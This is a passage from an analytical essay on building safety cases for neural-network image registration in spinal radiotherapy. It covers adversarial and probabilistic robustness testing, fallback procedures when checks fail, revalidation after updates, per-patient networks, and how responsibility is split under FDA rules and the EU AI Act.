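Other checks can catch some of the network's errors. The misalignment detector that Neylon and colleagues tested missed 5% of simulated vertebral errors. If a network matched the wrong vertebra in at most 1% of cases and the detector's failures were unrelated to the network's, both would fail in at most one case in 2,000. But both may well fail on a poor scan, and an attacker would try to make both fail. The manufacturer should therefore test the network and detector together on difficult scans instead of multiplying their error rates.

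These bounds don't apply to images that an attacker has chosen, and testing the network with known attacks doesn't fully solve this. If projected gradient descent fails on all 300 pairs, the manufacturer can say that this version of the attack succeeds on fewer than 1% of similar pairs, but a better attack might succeed on every one.

### Should the network withstand the worst case or the likely case?

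A manufacturer could try to show that no perturbation within a budget causes an unacceptable error, which is worst-case robustness. Alternatively, it could show that a random perturbation rarely does. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue for this second measure. They define it for a classifier as the probability that the predicted label stays correct when a random change is made to the image. For registration, with a tolerance $\tau$ in place of the label, it becomes

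$$R(x)=\Pr_{\delta\sim D}\Big[E\big(g_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\le\tau\Big]$$

Here $x$ is one patient's image pair and $D$ is a distribution of perturbations, such as the noise and scatter of a particular machine. As the linear example showed, a network can have an $R$ of nearly 1 under random noise and still fail against a matched pattern of the same size.

Zhang and colleagues tested two common networks that sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes, a task related to registration but much simpler. The smaller network classified 90.7% of clean images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77% for changes in colour saturation, 63% and 77% for the two directions of brightness change, and only 40% for motion blur. The larger network was more accurate on clean images but about as robust to motion blur, at 41%.

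These results are a good reason to test a network under ordinary disturbances, because accuracy on clean images predicted so little. They also show that the score depends on the distribution of disturbances, $D$, which is the measure's weakness. The same network would have scored higher with milder blur. A manufacturer that chooses $D$ freely could get almost any result, so the safety case should base $D$ on measurements, for example from the phantom scans that clinics take on their machines every day.

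The measure has an advantage in radiotherapy because it gives a separate value for each patient. Two networks could both succeed in 99% of cases on average, but one might have a 1% chance of failing at every session, whoever the patient is, while the other always fails on one patient in 100 and never on the rest. Among 100 patients with three sessions each, the first network would give about three patients one bad session each, and the second would give one patient three bad sessions. If the errors are 2 mm towards the cord, as in Wang's calculation, three bad sessions would take the cord dose above 20 Gy, but one would not. A manufacturer should therefore report how many patients fall below a minimum $R$, as well as the average.

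The calculation is feasible on one GPU. If 300 perturbed copies produce no failure, the same formula as before bounds one patient's failure rate at 1%. Testing 300 patients this way would require 90,000 registrations, or about 11 hours at VoxelMorph's speed.

Zhang and colleagues consider the probabilistic view more relevant to real use because it allows for some harmful perturbations and estimates how likely they are. This is convincing for scatter, noise and an ageing detector, but not for an attacker, who doesn't draw perturbations at random. No worst-case guarantee is available for a realistic attack either, because the certified bounds for networks that output numbers cover only far smaller perturbations.

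The most defensible choice is probably to certify probabilistic robustness for ordinary disturbances and to base the claim of safety against attackers on signed images and independent checks. Attack tests would still show how much the safety case depends on those protections, and whether a new version of the network is more vulnerable than the last. If changing the image by 5 Hounsfield units could alter the couch shift by 3 mm, the manufacturer should not let clinics switch off signature checking.

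### What happens when a check fails

A check is useful only if staff know what to do next. For this use, the software could compare the network's shift with a conventional algorithm's and stop if they differ by more than 2 mm along any axis. With the ordinary errors assumed earlier, about one registration in eight would exceed that limit without anything being wrong. A clinic that treats four spinal patients a day would have a false alarm about every other day.

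Staff could then work through a fixed sequence:

1. The therapists look for an obvious cause, such as a scan matched to the wrong vertebra or a patient who has moved.
2. They take a second CBCT if the first is poor, and run both methods again.
3. If the methods still disagree, a physicist and a physician align the scans by hand, using the vertebrae next to the target.
4. If the physicist and physician can't agree on an alignment within the tolerance, they postpone the session.

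If a signature is missing or invalid, staff should skip the sequence and fetch a clean copy of the planning CT from a protected backup. Matching the images by hand would not be enough, because anyone who altered the pixels may also have changed the contours or the plan.

The safety case also has to cover manual alignment, the fallback when the network fails. If therapists stop practising it because the network is nearly always right, they may be slow or inaccurate when they need it. De Biase, Sijtsema and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, list automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer's answer too readily, among the risks of networks that outline tumours. The same habit could make a therapist accept a wrong couch shift. A clinic could test for it by occasionally showing staff deliberately wrong alignments in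 training sessions and counting how many they notice.

### After an update

When a network's weights change, earlier test results no longer apply. The manufacturer should repeat the accuracy tests on the same reserved scans and compare the results patient by patient, because the average can stay the same even if registration now fails for some patients. It also has to compute new adversarial perturbations, since the old ones may not work on the new network even if it is just as vulnerable. Changes outside the network can matter as much. For example, an update to the treatment machine may alter how it reconstructs a CBCT, which changes the images the network receives.

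US manufacturers can agree some updates with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, the tests each new version must pass and the risks. In the EU, the Parliament's health committee wants to exempt certain device updates from a complete new assessment, caleaeuropeana.ro reports. Whether retraining a network should be exempt would depend on how well the manufacturer's tests detect new failures.

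Between updates, the clinic can record the difference between the network's shift and the conventional algorithm's at every session. With the random errors assumed earlier, these differences have a standard deviation of about 1 mm along each axis. After 50 registrations, the average difference has a standard error of 0.14 mm, so a constant bias of 0.5 mm would be clearly visible. This check would detect an edited gain map or a faulty update that affects all patients.

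Monitoring would be unlikely to detect an attack on a single patient. With three sessions, the standard error is 0.58 mm, so even a 1 mm bias could easily be due to chance. Monitoring also works only if the attack doesn't affect the conventional algorithm, and clinics shouldn't assume this when attackers know they use one.

De Biase and colleagues recommend that clinics monitor dose and patient outcomes as well as geometry. Outcomes come too late to be the main safeguard for positioning, because radiation injury to the spinal cord usually appears months after treatment. Recalculating the dose from the recorded positions would give an earlier warning.

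### A new network for each patient

The safety case so far assumes one network for all patients. Many recent tracking networks are instead trained for a single patient, which is easier because each network only has to handle one person's anatomy. In their 2026 review of fluoroscopy in particle therapy, Li and colleagues caution against training on the planning CT alone, since the anatomy may have changed by the day of treatment. They would prefer to train on a scan taken just before the beam comes on, but training currently takes hours or days, which is too long for a patient to wait on the couch.

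If a network could be trained for each patient in minutes, no regulator could examine its weights before use. Li and colleagues propose that regulators clear the training procedure and its tests once. A medical physicist would then test each patient's network and sign it off before treatment, much as physicists already check individual treatment plans. The test would produce results that a person can judge: the predicted tumour position drawn over X-ray frames that weren't used in training, maps of the image regions that influenced the prediction, and an estimate of its uncertainty. The manufacturer, the hospital and the physicist would share responsibility.

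Li and colleagues write that such networks can't be approved in advance as a fixed algorithm under the present US and Japanese systems. The FDA's change control plans may already offer a partial route to approval, since they can include changes that differ between sites or individual patients. But the manufacturer would have to describe those changes and their tests precisely, and it is unclear whether the FDA would accept weights used minutes after training.

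The proposal sensibly divides the evidence between the manufacturer and the physicist. The manufacturer could run the complete procedure for 300 patients and show that it produced an acceptable network for all of them, which would put an upper limit of about 1% on the share of bad networks. The physicist would then only need a test that can detect a bad network.

The physicist would have very little data for this. Ten seconds of fluoroscopy at 30 images a second gives 300 frames, but they cover only about three breaths. If the network's failures tend to last a whole breath, those frames amount to three independent tests, and passing all three is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The overlay would show whether the network is wrong most of the time, but would miss a failure that occurs only when the patient coughs.

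Explanation maps would add less than the proposal suggests. A map can show that the network relied on the diaphragm, as it should, without showing how far a small change near the diaphragm would move the output. Li and colleagues suggest testing the maps themselves by checking whether an explanation stays the same when the image changes slightly, and whether it reflects how the network reached its output.

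Li and colleagues want these checks in addition to the tests of geometry, image quality and adversarial perturbations mentioned earlier. The adversarial tests would include worst-case perturbations and realistic decoys, such as ribs, surgical clips and metal implants that a network could mistake for the target. They leave the pass thresholds to future standards, so their proposal doesn't supply the missing numerical test either.

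Individual training would make some attacks harder, because an intruder who prepares a perturbation days ahead can't know weights that don't exist yet. However, someone with the planning CT and the training software could train a similar network and compute a perturbation that is likely to transfer. The training scan would also become a target, because altering it could influence what the network learns. The physicist's software should therefore verify the signature on every scan before training begins.

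### Who is responsible for what

Only the manufacturer has the weights, so only the manufacturer can run the strongest attacks or give an independent laboratory the access to run them. It should publish the passing rate at each perturbation size, the attack it used, and the number of steps and restarts. It should tell clinics which patients, machines and scan settings the safety case covers. To help with commissioning, it could supply altered image pairs with known results, so that a physicist can confirm that the clinic's installation rejects them or raises an alarm.

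The clinic has to show that its scans resemble those in the manufacturer's tests. One way is to run the network alongside the existing software for several months, without using the network's output, and investigate every large disagreement between the two. The clinic also controls who can reach the archive, how it stores backups and whether therapists have enough time to look at the overlay. From August 2028, hospitals in the EU that use high-risk AI will have to follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

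The division of responsibility is less clear if the hospital builds or retrains the network. De Biase and colleagues note that the vendor handles compliance with the MDR for commercial software, whereas the hospital is responsible for software it develops itself. They also describe a study in which a hospital took a company's network for outlining breast tissue in radiotherapy and trained it on data from its own patients. A clinic could adapt a registration network to its own CBCT machine in the same way.

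Under the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the manufacturer's duties. The original manufacturer must then tell the hospital about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and provide technical access for testing, unless the manufacturer had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Companies that supply components to a manufacturer must agree in writing what information and access they will provide. The Act exempts suppliers of most free and open-source tools from this written agreement, so a company or hospital that builds on public code, such as VoxelMorph's, would have to run the attack tests itself.
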